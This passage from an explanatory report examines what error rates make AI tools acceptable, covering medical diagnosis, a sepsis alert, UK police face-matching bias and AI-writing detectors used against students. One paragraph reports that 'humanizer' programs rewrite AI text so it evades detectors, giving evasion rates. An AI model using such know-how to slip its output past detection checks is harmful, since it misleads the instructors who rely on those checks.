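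A third option is a fixed ceiling on one kind of error, such as telling no more than 5% of people with osteoarthritis that they don't have it. The osteoarthritis tool's 13% error rate combines missed cases with false alarms, so we can't tell from it whether the tool would meet that ceiling. Aidoc's goal of 80% sensitivity for its lung-clot software amounted to a ceiling of 20% on missed clots. Ceilings appeal to people who think some harms should not be traded for benefits to others. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, comes close to this view. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* quotes him as saying that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". A ceiling on missed cases also requires a limit on false alarms, because a tool that diagnosed osteoarthritis in everyone would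 never miss a case.

The last standard is to minimize the total harm from errors. Van Calster and colleagues favor weighing errors this way for medical AI. In Copenhagen, a missed diagnosis could lead to an unnecessary MRI scan or keyhole surgery, while a false diagnosis could delay treatment for the real cause of the pain. A hospital using this standard might accept a tool that makes more errors than its staff if those errors do little harm and the tool frees radiologists for harder work. It could also reject a tool that makes fewer but more harmful errors.

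### Do people expect more of machines?

Staff in the Copenhagen department wanted AI to make fewer mistakes than people. At a morning conference in February 2022, the team asked them what error rate they would accept on knee osteoarthritis from radiologists and reporting radiographers, and then from AI. The average answers were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

The averages come from 44 members of the department, including secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists, and the team did not record anyone's job. The team also excluded a 45th respondent, who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. Everyone answered the question about people first, which may have influenced their answer about AI.

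The 6.8% error limit for AI would have ruled out both the tool and the human readers in the research study, whose error rates started at 10%. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that staff fear errors they cannot predict or explain, and that human colleagues have built up goodwill that software lacks.

Patients do not all share this preference. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, people with an eye disease ranked ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. The error rate and the presence of a second check mattered much more to them than whether a human or an AI made the decision, and they hardly cared whether the checker was human. But Silverberg, writing for the Radiological Society of North America, reports a survey in which only 20.4% of patients would accept AI as the sole reader of their scans, even if it was quicker or more accurate.

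The two results may differ because ranking options forces people to make trade-offs, while a direct question does not. Both are compatible with patients wanting a second check. An institution has good reason to set a lower error limit for AI if the tool's errors are harder to spot or affect more people at once. Distrust alone is a weaker reason, because a limit based on it could leave patients with the less accurate reader.

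### Putting a cost on each error

The lowest-cost standard has a simple formula, which again uses prevalence (π), sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). Let C_FN be the cost of a missed case (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Missed cases make up a share π(1 − Se) of all cases and false alarms a share (1 − π)(1 − Sp), so:

Expected cost per case = π(1 − Se)·C_FN + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)·C_FP

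The costs can be in money, days of illness or any other unit. Only the ratio between them affects which option is cheapest.

A related rule covers what to do about a single flag. Suppose the probability that it is right is p. Ignoring it has an expected cost of p·C_FN, and acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_FP. Acting is cheaper when p·C_FN is greater than (1 − p)·C_FP, which rearranges to:

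p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The sepsis alert at Mass General Brigham shows how much the choice of policy depends on the costs of errors. The table compares three policies per 1,000 hospital encounters, using the published results for a threshold of 9 and for the higher threshold that caught 60% of cases. One false alarm costs one unit, and the cost ratios are invented.

| Policy | Missed cases | False alarms | Cost if a miss is 10 times as bad | Cost if a miss is 30 times as bad |
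|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 29.4 | 0 | 294 | 881 |
| Higher threshold | 11.8 | 70.5 | 188 | 423 |
| Threshold of 9 | 5.2 | 187.3 | 239 | 342 |

The higher threshold does the least harm if a missed case is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold of 9 does the least harm if it is 30 times as bad. The better choice changes at a ratio of about 18, because lowering the threshold to 9 adds roughly 18 false alarms for each extra case of sepsis it catches. The hospital would do better with no alerts if the ratio were below about 4, and by checking every patient if it were above about 150.

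The rule for single flags gives the same answer, but it is easy to misapply. At a ratio of 10, acting on a flag is worthwhile when it has more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being right. At the threshold of 9, 11.4% of flags are right, so acting on all of them is better than ignoring all of them. But only about 5% of the *extra* flags that come from lowering the threshold are right, so those aren't worth acting on, even though the average for all flags is above 9%.

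A false alarm takes up a nurse's time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics, while a missed case may lead to a patient's death. Somebody has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to treat one patient earlier. A benchmark can't determine that number, and two hospitals with identical test results could reasonably choose different ones.

Choosing a threshold by formula still involves a judgment about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Dutta and colleagues arrived at a threshold of 9 by weighting sensitivity and specificity equally. That minimizes total harm only if a missed case is worse than a false alarm by the same factor that patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it. At Mass General Brigham, this means treating a missed case as 33 times as bad as a false alarm. Under the definition of sepsis based on hospital quality reporting, which found fewer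 cases, the ratio would be 83. Untreated sepsis does a patient the same harm under either definition, so neither ratio is a considered view of how bad that harm is.

The harm from an error also depends on what people do with a flag. A second look at a photograph does little harm if the match is wrong, so a low probability can justify it. But if arresting an innocent person is nine times as bad as missing a suspect, an arrest is justified only when the match has more than a 90% chance of being right. Universities face a similar choice when they set the standard of proof for accusing a student.

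The main objection to this approach is that it adds up losses that fall on different people. A face-matching tool may have a low total loss because it helps thousands of crime victims, but that help does little for the people it wrongly makes into suspects. The objection is stronger if most of those people belong to the same few groups.

### How an average hides a group

Like overall sensitivity, a tool's overall false positive rate is a weighted average, so a high rate in a small group barely changes it. A test of the face-matching software used with the UK's Police National Database shows how much a group's rate can differ from the overall rate.

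The software is FaceVACS-DBScan ID, version 5.5, from the German company Cognitec. Police submit a picture of an unknown person, and the software looks for similar faces among custody photographs of people they have detained. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested it for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches using photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. The database contained about 180,000 images, most of them real custody photographs, with equal numbers from six groups defined by ethnicity and gender.

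In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's photograph was in the database, so the laboratory could measure sensitivity. In another 3,914, it was not, so any match was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one match above the threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
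| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall error rate of 2.7% differs greatly from the rate for almost every group. The 5.5% rate for Black people is also misleading, because it combines 9.9% for Black women with 0.4% for Black men. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, but chance cannot explain the gap between them and white women, whose rate was 0.1%.

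The overall rate at 0.80 would be even lower, about 0.7%, if the people in the probe images had the same mix of white, Asian and Black people as the 2021 census for England and Wales. An agency with a 1% ceiling on false positives would then approve the software, although the rate for Black women would still be 9.9%. A ceiling needs to apply to each group separately, and the groups need to be narrow enough to reveal a problem like this one.

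Equalizing one error rate across groups may not equalize the other. At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives for any group, but it found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, while a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion.

When facial recognition produces a false match, the innocent person it identifies is someone whose photograph is already in the database, usually from the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Asian men made up about 7% of those arrests but 27% of the false matches at a threshold of 0.70, while white men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of false matches.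 The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect fairness more than the software's own bias does.

These percentages don't measure how often police identify the wrong person. The national database holds about 19 million custody images, roughly a hundred times as many as the test database, which gives the software far more chances to find a lookalike. The volunteers' photographs were also generally good, while police often have only a frame of security video.

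### Why police raised the threshold and lowered it again

UK police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the national database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates police forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month.

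Forces had complained that the change gave them fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey, reporting for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, obtained NPCC documents showing that the share of searches with a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number with a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. The documents acknowledged that the change had reduced bias but described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces said a once effective tactic now produced results of limited benefit.

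The police case has some merit. A missed match can leave a dangerous person free, and officers also use the searches to identify missing and dead people. The Home Office argues that the software never makes a decision by itself. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine a match, treat it as intelligence rather than evidence, and look for other evidence before acting. If these checks catch most wrong matches, a false positive does much less harm.

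Critics replied that the police were accepting discrimination to get more leads. Fussey questioned whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias, and pointed out that wrong matches also waste police time.

The drop from 56% to 14% does not settle the argument, because it measures possible matches rather than correct ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true matches. If the same was true of police searches, nearly all the lost leads were false and the higher threshold did little harm. But poor images tend to lower the scores of true matches too, so the real loss could have been much greater. To know whether the higher threshold did too much harm, the NPCC needed to check how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. The published extracts from its documents do not include that count.

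The Home Office and NPCC refused to disclose the threshold now in use, but the Home Office's summary reports sensitivity of over 99% at the police's operational setting. In the laboratory's tests, sensitivity reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. Police therefore probably use a setting that, in those tests, produced false matches in about one in ten or more searches for Black women.

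### What happened in 2026

As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. On 8 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. The software had matched him with video of a burglar in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day, but that police held him for almost ten hours.

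Choudhury's photograph was in the database because he had been wrongfully arrested in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Thames Valley Police admitted to him that bias in the software may have contributed to the new arrest, but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying officers had made their own visual comparison. He is seeking damages on grounds that include false imprisonment and breach of equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

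One arrest cannot show how often such errors happen or prove that the lower threshold caused this one, but it is evidence that a false match can do more than waste an officer's time. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some investigators did not know the matches were not evidence, and that officers had relied on them too heavily in a small number of cases. The inspectors also reported that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage.

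A court ruling in April left open what error rate is acceptable. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition, which scans the faces of passers-by. Officers had stopped Thompson after the system matched him to a picture of his brother. The judges considered whether the policy gave officers too much discretion and concluded that it did not. The case did not concern the national database, and the claimants did not sue under public bodies' duty to consider equality. They are raising money for an appeal, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*.

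Better software could make the choice much easier. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another vendor, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, in the laboratory's tests, the new software found every true match and returned no false ones for any group across a range of thresholds. That is a large improvement on Cognitec's results, although blurred images and a much bigger database will be a harder test. In March 2026 the replacement was still awaiting trials with police.

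Cognitec says the police could already have had better software. A company representative told Biometric Update that later versions were more accurate and much less biased than version 5.5. Version 5.9 was current at the time.

### Who set the limit, and who knew

In *Police: Biometrics* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones said that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council. The aim is to balance fairness against finding true matches. The Home Office supplies the software but does not issue guidance on thresholds.

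This amounts to the lowest-cost standard, but without published costs. The NPCC was able to tighten the limit and then relax it a month later, after forces that wanted more matches complained. The people most likely to appear as false matches had no part in the decision. The government has not set a limit for live facial recognition either. In February 2026, Jones told Parliament that the Home Office had not decided what proportion of misidentifications would be acceptable.

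The people who might have objected to the lower threshold learned of the problem late. The laboratory gave the Home Office its first findings in March 2024, and ministers heard about the bias that October, according to Jones. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, found out only in late November 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The public learned of the results on 4 December 2025, more than a year after the police raised the threshold and lowered it again.

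Elected police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces in England and Wales, complained that nobody had told the affected communities about the bias in facial recognition. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), they argued that if the bias had harmed no one, that was "more by luck than design", and called for independent assessment before police use such tools.

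A police force can be more cautious without waiting for a national rule. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new laws on police facial recognition and an independent watchdog to oversee it on 4 November 2026.

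## When is an AI writing detector accurate enough to accuse a student?

A detector's score can be a good reason to ask a student how they wrote an essay, but it is weak proof of misconduct on its own. The best commercial detectors now rarely flag text that people wrote without AI. They are far more likely to flag text that people wrote themselves and only edited with AI, and many courses allow some AI editing. Universities also don't know how often detectors wrongly flag work by particular groups, such as students writing in a second language.

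### How detectors score an essay

Plagiarism software can show an instructor the passage a student copied. AI text has no original to compare, so a detector has to estimate from the writing itself whether AI wrote it. Some tools measure perplexity (how hard each word is to predict from the words before it) and burstiness (how much that difficulty varies through the text). Language models tend to choose likely words, so smooth, predictable prose looks more like AI. GPTZero relies on these measures, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its competitor Pangram is instead a classifier, which learns the patterns that separate human and AI writing from many examples of both.

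Turnitin, a company whose plagiarism software many universities already use, also has a trained model. The model ignores lists, tables and references and needs at least 300 words of prose. It gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account, and labels sentences above a threshold as AI. The instructor sees the percentage of sentences with that label, so a result of 60% doesn't mean a 60% chance that the student cheated. In a paper of a few hundred words, the result is mostly all or nothing, so Turnitin warns that a mixture of human and AI writing could be labeled entirely AI.

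Turnitin aims to keep its false positive rate for whole papers below 1%, and before each release it tests the model on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT. To keep false positives low, it accepts missing more AI-written text, so a paper scored as 50% AI-written could be as much as 65%. The 1% target applies only to scores of 20% or more. Since July 2024 instructors have seen an asterisk in place of any score from 1% to 19%, because Turnitin found more false positives in that range. Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* tells instructors that a score should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student".

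### How often is a flag right?

The chance that a flag is right depends partly on how many papers are AI-written, which staff may overlook if they take a 1% false positive rate to mean that a flag is 99% certain. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary detector that catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If 10 papers in 1,000 are AI-written, the detector flags 9 of them and about 10 human-written papers, so a flag is right 48% of the time. If 100 are AI-written, a flag is right 91% of the time.

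The table uses the formula for positive predictive value to extend their example to other false positive rates. The 61% column matches the average rate for second-language writers in a 2023 study of older detectors.

| Share of papers that are AI-written | Flag is right if 0.1% of human papers are flagged | 1% | 10% | 61% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 48% | 8% | 1% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 50% | 14% |
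| 20% | 99.6% | 96% | 69% | 27% |
| 30% | 99.7% | 97% | 79% | 39% |

Even people who know detectors well confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. Turnitin's chief product officer, Chechitelli, wrote in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* that a false positive rate of about 4% for sentences means a 4% chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the blogger veryfineprint, who tested Pangram, took its advertised false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that only one flag in 10,000 would be wrong. At that rate, if 1% of texts were AI-written and Pangram caught 90% of them, about one flag in 90 would be wrong.

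Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, so misconduct must be more likely than not. A flag meets that standard when the share of AI-written papers, π, is greater than FPR / (FPR + Se), where FPR is the false positive rate and Se the sensitivity. For Bassett and colleagues' detector, that threshold is 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%. This standard gives equal weight to a wrongful finding and a missed case. A university that considered a wrongful finding 20 times as bad would need to be more than 95% certain, and a flag provides that certainty only when more than about 18% of papers are AI-written.

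A university that knows a detector's false positive rate can sometimes show that most of its flags are right, even without knowing how many students used AI. Bassett and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that this unknown means a score can never meet the standard. At a false positive rate of 1%, false flags can't exceed 1% of all papers, so if a detector flags more than 2% of them, most of its flags must be right. Turnitin lets administrators see scores across the whole institution, so a university could check the flag rate. But the conclusion depends entirely on the 1% false positive rate, which is much harder to verify.

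### Students the 1% may not describe

Suppose second-language writers submit 5% of papers, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of the papers they write themselves and 0.5% of those other students write themselves. The overall false positive rate is just under 1%, so the vendor could truthfully advertise a rate below 1%. If 10% of papers in each group are AI-written and the detector catches 90% of them, a flag is right about 95% of the time for other students but only 50% of the time for second-language writers. A panel that relied on the overall rate would wrongly treat a flag against a second-language writer as strong evidence.

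Turnitin says its training data included second-language writers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company responded to early evidence of bias by reporting that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, which it no longer scores. There is only anecdotal evidence so far, according to the same paper, that detectors misread autistic people's writing as AI-generated. These gaps may be small in current tools, but a panel judging one student needs evidence of that.

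A larger problem is that detectors also flag students who use AI in ways their course allows. Vendors mostly measure false positives on text written before ChatGPT. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on published abstracts with light AI edits, and Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Those flags would be correct in a course that bans all AI, but they would be false accusations in one that allows help with wording. No vendor's false positive rate includes them.

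In a hypothetical class, students broke the rules in 20% of papers, used AI only for permitted light editing in 30%, and used no AI in the other 50%. If a detector flagged 90% of the rule-breaking papers, 40% of the edited papers and 1% of the papers written without AI, 59% of the papers it flagged would involve misconduct. If it flagged 70% of the edited papers instead, that share would fall to 46%, below the 50% threshold for the balance of probabilities.

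Turnitin reports that in most cases its detector did not flag changes by Grammarly and other grammar checkers, but it expects the detector to flag text drafted or paraphrased by Grammarly's generative features. A student may not know which kind of feature they used. Palmer (2026), in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*, reports that academics themselves have no consensus on where acceptable help ends and dishonesty begins, and that many are reluctant to disclose their own AI use.

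A student also faces the risk many times. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written papers and its errors are independent, a student who submits 40 such papers during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose style resembles AI text is likely to be flagged repeatedly, while most students never are. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study of real university applications, found very low false positive rates for single essays but higher rates for applicants, who each submitted several. Counting "mixed" results as AI also raised the rates sharply, so a university needs to decide which labels it will act on.

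### Washington State drops Turnitin's detector

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 and kept the plagiarism software. Davis (2026) told instructors in a memo, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, that the university had run 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in fall 2024, and that even a 1% false positive rate would have meant almost 1,485 false flags.

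That figure is the maximum at a 1% false positive rate, because only human-written papers can produce false positives. If 20% of the papers were AI-written, there would be about 1,190 false flags in one term, which is still a lot. The true rate could also be higher than 1%. Davis noted that other studies had found higher rates, especially for neurodivergent students and those with English as a second language.

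The university's hearing records are better evidence of what happened to students. From 2023 to 2025, a third of the hearing board's AI-use cases ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted only a detector result. Some of those students may have used AI and others may have spent weeks defending their own work, but the board could not tell which. The university already barred cases based only on a detector result. This rule protected students from being found responsible, but it did not stop instructors from accusing them.

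A working group at Mount Royal University in Calgary recommended in August 2026 that instructors avoid all AI detectors, and is also recommending that the university switch off Turnitin's. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) lists other institutions that have turned the feature off, including the University of Waterloo, which reported that in its own tests Turnitin had labeled human-written text as 100% AI. Under the more permissive policy described in the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, staff can use the detector as one of several sources of information, but a high score is not proof, and they have to consider whether the assignment or the student's style is formulaic.

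### What tests have found since 2023

Much of the evidence against detectors comes from studies of tools that vendors have since updated or withdrawn. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English writers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of these essays as AI-written, but almost none of those by American eighth-graders. When the researchers rewrote the non-native essays with a wider vocabulary, false flags fell by nearly half. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detectors the same year, and none reached 80% accuracy. Perkins and colleagues (2024) found that seven detectors correctly identified 39.5% of unmodified AI texts. Simple changes, such as adding spelling errors, cut that by 17.4 percentage points. Turnitin's accuracy fell from 50% to 7.9%.

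People still cite these figures as if they described current software, as they do with figures for the first version of Epic's sepsis model. In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (November 2026), Goldbach, the founder of a plagiarism-detection company, used the 61% figure as evidence that detectors fail. That figure is good evidence that the seven tools of 2023 were biased, and a reason to test current tools for the same bias.

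Some universities advise staff to confirm a flag by running the essay through more detectors. The 2023 results are still useful for judging this advice. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 essays, but if they had made their errors independently, all seven would have flagged at most about 3. The detectors tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement added much less evidence than it seemed to.

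Commercial detectors have done much better in newer tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, University of Chicago, 2025) used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and versions of each written by four AI models. Epoch AI tested the detectors available in June 2026 on 495 human passages, all from before ChatGPT, and 594 AI passages. It prompted the models either with a simple request or with five samples of an author's work to imitate.

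| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jabarian and Imas, at a threshold of 0.5** | | | |
| Human text wrongly flagged | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| AI text missed, by model | 1.3–2.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 2.7–37.3% |
| **Epoch AI, default settings** | | | |
| Human text wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| AI text missed, simple request | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| AI text missed, imitating an author | 10.1% | 10.8% | 17.8% |

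These are strong results, and a university that rejects all detectors because of the 2023 studies is ignoring them. The choice of tool also matters a great deal, since an older open-source detector in the Chicago study wrongly flagged 95% of human passages at the same threshold.

Neither test shows how accurate a detector would be on the work of a university's own students. The Chicago passages were news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and Epoch's were by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Neither test included student essays or reported results by the writer's first language, and neither tested Turnitin. With zero errors in 495 passages, the true error rate could still be about 0.6%, or higher because the passages came from only 99 authors. At Washington State's volume, a 0.6% rate could mean hundreds of false flags a term.

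Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution set the highest false positive rate it will accept, adjust each detector's threshold to stay under that cap, and choose a detector by comparing how much AI text each one then misses. They recommend a strict cap for education. Pangram was the only detector to meet a cap of 0.5% without missing much more AI text, and at a cap of 0.01% it still missed only about 1% of the text from most models. The result at 0.01% is less certain, because a single false flag among the 1,992 passages would be a rate of 0.05%.

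The approach has a big advantage over accepting a vendor's default because the university must state how many false accusations it will tolerate. If Pangram's claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 held for students, Washington State would have had at most 15 false flags instead of 1,485. To support that claim with 95% confidence, a university would need to test about 30,000 human-written papers and get no false flags.

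Detectors can also miss AI text that students disguise with "humanizers," programs that rewrite it to avoid detection. In 2025 Jabarian and Imas found that one humanizer, StealthGPT, got about half or more of its texts past GPTZero in most genres, but few past Pangram. A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reported that more than 96% of humanized rewrites evaded both detectors. The evasion rate probably depends on the humanizer and the kind of text. Either way, detectors will tend to catch students who did not try to hide their use of AI.

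### Are human judges better?

Banning detectors leaves instructors to rely on their own suspicions, which are also sometimes wrong. Davis cites research in which people who used AI regularly were better than novices at recognizing its output, but could still have false positive rates of 4% or more. A 4% rate is four times what Turnitin claims for its detector, and most instructors are probably less skilled than these regular users. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* describes markers who suspected AI use and gave genuine student work lower grades for being "too perfect".

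Rereading an essay after a detector has flagged it is not an independent check. Bassett and colleagues point out that staff may look for lists, stock phrases or tidy punctuation and treat them as confirmation, though models write that way because people do. They also reject confessions as evidence, since an innocent student may confess under pressure. Fabricated references are more useful, because submitting them is misconduct whether a person or an AI invented them.

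Mount Royal's working group recommends relying on instructors' judgment and conversations with students. Unlike a detector or a second reading, a conversation can produce new evidence, such as notes or an explanation of the argument. Without that evidence, relying on instructors' judgment could lead to more wrongful accusations than relying on a good detector.

### Newby v. Adelphi

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York trial court ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a student accused of using AI. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, had worked on a history essay with a tutor from the university's support program. Turnitin scored it as 100% AI. His professor gave it a zero and reported him. The university's academic integrity officer then found a violation and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby denied using AI and submitted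 results from two other detectors that had rated the essay as human-written.

The professor told the court that he did not treat the Turnitin score as conclusive, according to Newsday. He said the essay was also too advanced for a first-year student, lacked required details and cited works he had not assigned. Adelphi defended Turnitin in its legal filings as "reliable, accurate and an important tool", Newsday also reported.

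The court did not decide whether that was true. It annulled the finding mainly because of an email from the professor to Newby. The professor wrote that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but that it seemed to hold students responsible by default, and he encouraged Newby to object. Justice Randy Sue Marber concluded that the email undermined the accusation. She also found that Adelphi had denied Newby the adviser he was entitled to under its rules, had not considered his evidence from the other detectors, and had let the same officer decide both the case and the appeal.

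A university could correct all those faults and keep using Turnitin, so the ruling does not establish that detector scores are too unreliable to use. Under the ruling, however, a New York university can lose if it accepts one detector's result and ignores others that disagree. The two results in Newby's favor were not strong proof of innocence, since detectors also miss AI text.

### The English ombudsman's cases

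The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, published six case summaries about AI in July 2025. Five involved students accused of misconduct. Like the New York court, the OIA looked mainly at how universities had handled the evidence.

One of the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* summaries concerns an essay by an autistic student that AI detection software had flagged. The university had not properly considered the student's essay plans and notes, and the panel had not shared all of its comparisons between the essay and the student's other work. The same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted the student wrote without AI. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then reconsidered and found no misconduct.

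In two cases, Turnitin flagged work by international students. One university shared none of its evidence before the viva, an oral examination on the work, and ignored the student's point about using Grammarly. The OIA upheld the student's complaint. The other university recorded that a student had admitted to AI paraphrasing when, according to the transcript, the student had described looking up synonyms on Google. That university also never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA told it to reconsider the AI allegation but left a separate finding of collusion in place.

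The remaining two accusations had more evidence behind them. In one, a postgraduate's essay cited references that did not exist, but the university had not explained why it rejected the student's account of the errors or the earlier drafts. It offered to review the case again, and the OIA recorded the complaint as settled. In the other, the only one of the five cases that the university won outright, the student had admitted using AI in a dissertation without declaring it. The OIA was satisfied that the panel had also considered draft notes and the student's written and oral responses.

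These cases can't show how often detectors are wrong, because they include only students who complained and whose cases the OIA chose to publish. The OIA has received few such complaints. Under its guidance, the *Casework note*, the university bears the burden of proof and should share detector reports, weigh the software's limitations and consider whether assumptions about AI use are biased against a student because of their disability or first language.

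Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reports that a major Australian university used AI to accuse about 6,000 students of misconduct in 2024, mostly for using AI, and that many had done nothing wrong.

### What universities do instead

The main alternative is to check what students know while they do the work. The University of Sydney divides assessments into a secure "lane", where staff can control AI use, and an open one, where they don't try to. Washington State recommends this model to its instructors. Mount Royal's working group suggests in-class writing, drafts submitted in stages and oral defenses.

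File histories, vivas and supervised exams each have weaknesses. Bassett and colleagues point out that AI agents can now produce a convincing history of drafts and revisions, so a saved file history doesn't prove authorship. An honest student can fail a viva because they have forgotten the details, and the OIA advises universities to allow for the time since submission. Supervised exams prevent most AI use but can't test everything that a long research essay does.

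The main obstacle to the alternatives is staff time. Aformeziem, in *Catching the wrong students*, argues for oral defenses and staged submissions, but accepts a reader's objection that take-home essays are easy to run at scale and that the credible alternatives take more staff time per student. Another reader suggests that a five-minute conversation may be more reliable than a detector score. Holding one for every assessment Washington State ran through Turnitin in fall 2024 would take about 12,400 hours. Holding one for a random 5% of those assessments would take about 620 hours, and the random selection would mean that the conversation carried no accusation.

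## How can an institution test a tool before relying on it?

An institution can first test a tool on its own past cases, then on live cases with the output hidden from staff, and finally with a small group of staff who use it. Each stage costs more than the last and comes closer to everyday use, so stopping as soon as a tool fails saves money.

| Step | What it can reveal that the step before cannot |
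|---|---|
| 1. Write down the decision and the error limits | Disagreement about what the tool is for |
| 2. Draw local cases | Differences between the vendor's cases and the institution's own |
| 3. Fix the reference standard | Cases on which experts disagree about the right answer |
| 4. Run the past cases | Local error rates, overall and by group |
| 5. Run a silent trial | Missing or late data, broken connections, and good results that depended on hindsight |
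| 6. Run a limited pilot | What staff do with the output |
| 7. Decide | Whether the evidence meets the limits from step 1 |

### Setting up the test

The institution should set the conditions for acceptable performance before anyone sees the test results, because people are tempted to relax a limit that a promising tool has just missed.

The test cases should be a random or consecutive sample from the department that will use the tool, with difficult cases left in. A hospital that trained its copy of a model on its own records, as Mass General Brigham did with the sepsis alert, has to test it on later records. A university testing an AI-writing detector needs essays whose authorship is certain. It would learn more from essays that current students write under supervision, including some edited with AI afterwards, than from the pre-ChatGPT papers that vendors use.

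*High Time for Pathology AI* lists agreement among several experts, an additional laboratory test, and the patient's later outcome as reference standards. Experts should judge the cases without seeing the tool's output, which could sway them. Measuring how often they agree with each other is also useful, because Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues report that two physicians rating the same task commonly diverge by 30% to 40% or more.

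### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a tool makes no errors in n cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

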